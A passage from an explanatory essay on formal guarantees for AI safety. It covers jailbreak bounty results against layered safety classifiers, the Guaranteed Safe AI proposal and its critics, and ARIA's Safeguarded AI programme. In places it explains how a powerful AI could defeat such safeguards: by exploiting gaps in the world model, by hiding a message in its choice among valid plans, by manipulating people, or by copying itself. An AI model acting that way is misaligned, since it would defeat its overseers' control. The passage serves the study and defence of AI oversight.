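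| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Answer checked together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Testers attacked the final version for about 1,736 hours. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost far less to run than the earlier designs. The trend is encouraging, but the vulnerability counts are small. Even if the final version were exactly as vulnerable as the one before it, testers would have about a 48% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent.

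The third design shows that a report of no universal jailbreaks does not mean that none exist. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Unlike seL4's isolation, the classifiers' robustness has not been mathematically proved, so the only way to learn how they fare against better attackers is to have such attackers test them.

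### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes another way to get guarantees about advanced AI. Before a powerful system could act on the world, its proposed action would have to pass a safeguard with three parts: a world model, which describes what could happen as a result of each action; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the action meets the specification according to the world model.

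Suppose an AI system controls the pump of a water tank that overflows above 100 centimetres:

- The world model states that the level rises by 2 to 5 centimetres a minute while the pump runs, and doesn't rise while it is off.
- The specification requires the level never to exceed 100.
- The verifier lets the pump run for the next minute only if the level is at most 95.

If the pump runs, the level is at most 95 + 5 = 100 a minute later. If it doesn't, the level doesn't rise. So the tank never overflows, whatever the AI system proposes, just as the email gate's theorem held for any language model.

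The world model here predicts a range for the tank's level rather than an exact value. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this a sound overapproximation, meaning that the range can be wide as long as it includes everything that can really happen. The guarantee can also be a probability, such as at most a 1% chance of overflow. But if a storm can add 8 centimetres in a minute, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies to the real tank.

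### Dickson's objections and the reply

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the physical world is full of things as hard to predict as a storm. Engineers formally verified software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Despite enormous investment in self-driving cars, none comes with a proof that it won't crash.

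Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulation, researchers couldn't measure a real body well enough to set the starting conditions. A customer who received the proof would also have to establish that it described their particular machine.

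*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a guarantee needs much less than a full prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could try to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This check would reject some useful gene therapies along with the dangerous sequences, which is acceptable for a safety rule. According to the paper, even this is too hard at present. The check also covers less than Dickson's question, since a virus that destroyed crops would pass. For the customer's problem, the paper suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular machine.

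Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help with models and specifications before it is too late. The AI-written proofs of 2026 support the first prediction. The second is still open, and people who work on software verification also identify specifications as the bottleneck.

### Designing systems so that proofs are possible

Robin Young makes a more theoretical objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits, partly because even simplified versions of the checking problem belong to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

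Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro answer objections of this kind by arguing that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that their safety is provable. The seL4 developers designed their kernel this way. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that can't make pathogens on a specified list, and AI hardware that stops working outside a permitted place or time. These examples are much narrower than the harmless DNA machine that Dickson criticises.

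They would also let an untrusted AI system create the designs. It would supply a proof with each design, and a small trusted program would check the proof, much as CompCert checks its register allocation. Omohundro has said he aims to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, not to prove that the AI system itself behaves well.

That leaves older infrastructure exposed for as long as it remains in use. It also leaves open whether a program's own messages could trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's server. Ruling that out is harder because it would require a model of every server the program might contact.

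### Narrow specifications and strong optimizers

Much of the disagreement is about whether narrow specifications are enough. The two sides agree about chatbots. Dickson doesn't expect a chatbot to come with a proof that it never misinforms, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. It recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. It argues that many narrow guarantees would add up, because secure software and infrastructure would limit what a hostile person or AI system could do. Dickson replies that the most serious threats involve people and open environments, which the narrow guarantees don't cover. Both can be right, since verified water pumps would be valuable even though they would not stop an AI system from persuading an engineer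 to open a valve by hand.

The other dispute is whether anyone should trust a world model when a powerful optimizer is looking for its errors. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches the world. An ordinary controller would rarely encounter a gap in the water tank model, such as a second inlet that the model leaves out, but a system that gained from a fuller tank would look for one.

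The defenders propose to monitor the system as it runs and switch to a simple backup controller when measurements leave the predicted range. For the tank, the backup would turn off the pump. But if the level can actually rise by 8 centimetres, the first measurement that reveals the error could be 103 centimetres, after the tank has overflowed. A monitor helps only if the specification leaves a margin for errors in the model, and only with quantities that someone thought to measure.

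An AI system could also pass on hidden information through its choice of plan. If 1,024 plans satisfy the specification, the choice of one can carry a ten-bit message. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system could then only give the answer or withhold it, which carries at most one bit. Many practical problems have more than one good solution, so the paper also allows a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry.

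The response also limits how capable the AI systems it covers can be. They may be able to manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers, but they are "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles". This concedes part of the critics' point. The limit may still be too high, because an attacker doesn't need new physics to exploit what a model leaves out. Timing attacks already exploit what seL4's model of a processor leaves out, even though people designed and documented the processor. A model of a power grid or a living cell would leave out much more.

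### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple started it in 2024 to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work behind verified "gatekeepers". It has since become much more like HACMS, whose founding manager, Kathleen Fisher, now heads ARIA.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a phase that would have trained specialised AI systems for the programme. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to develop many of the necessary abilities. The agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had wrongly assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Projects already under way, including one on pharmaceutical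 supply chains, continue to their planned end.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moves £18 million from training AI systems to open-source tools that let many AI agents write models and proofs together. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before and is starting with cybersecurity instead. She cites seL4's resistance to the HACMS red team as evidence that the approach can work.

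ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call for these projects also offered £2 million to £3 million for a red team that attacks with AI tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). The programme runs until the end of 2027.
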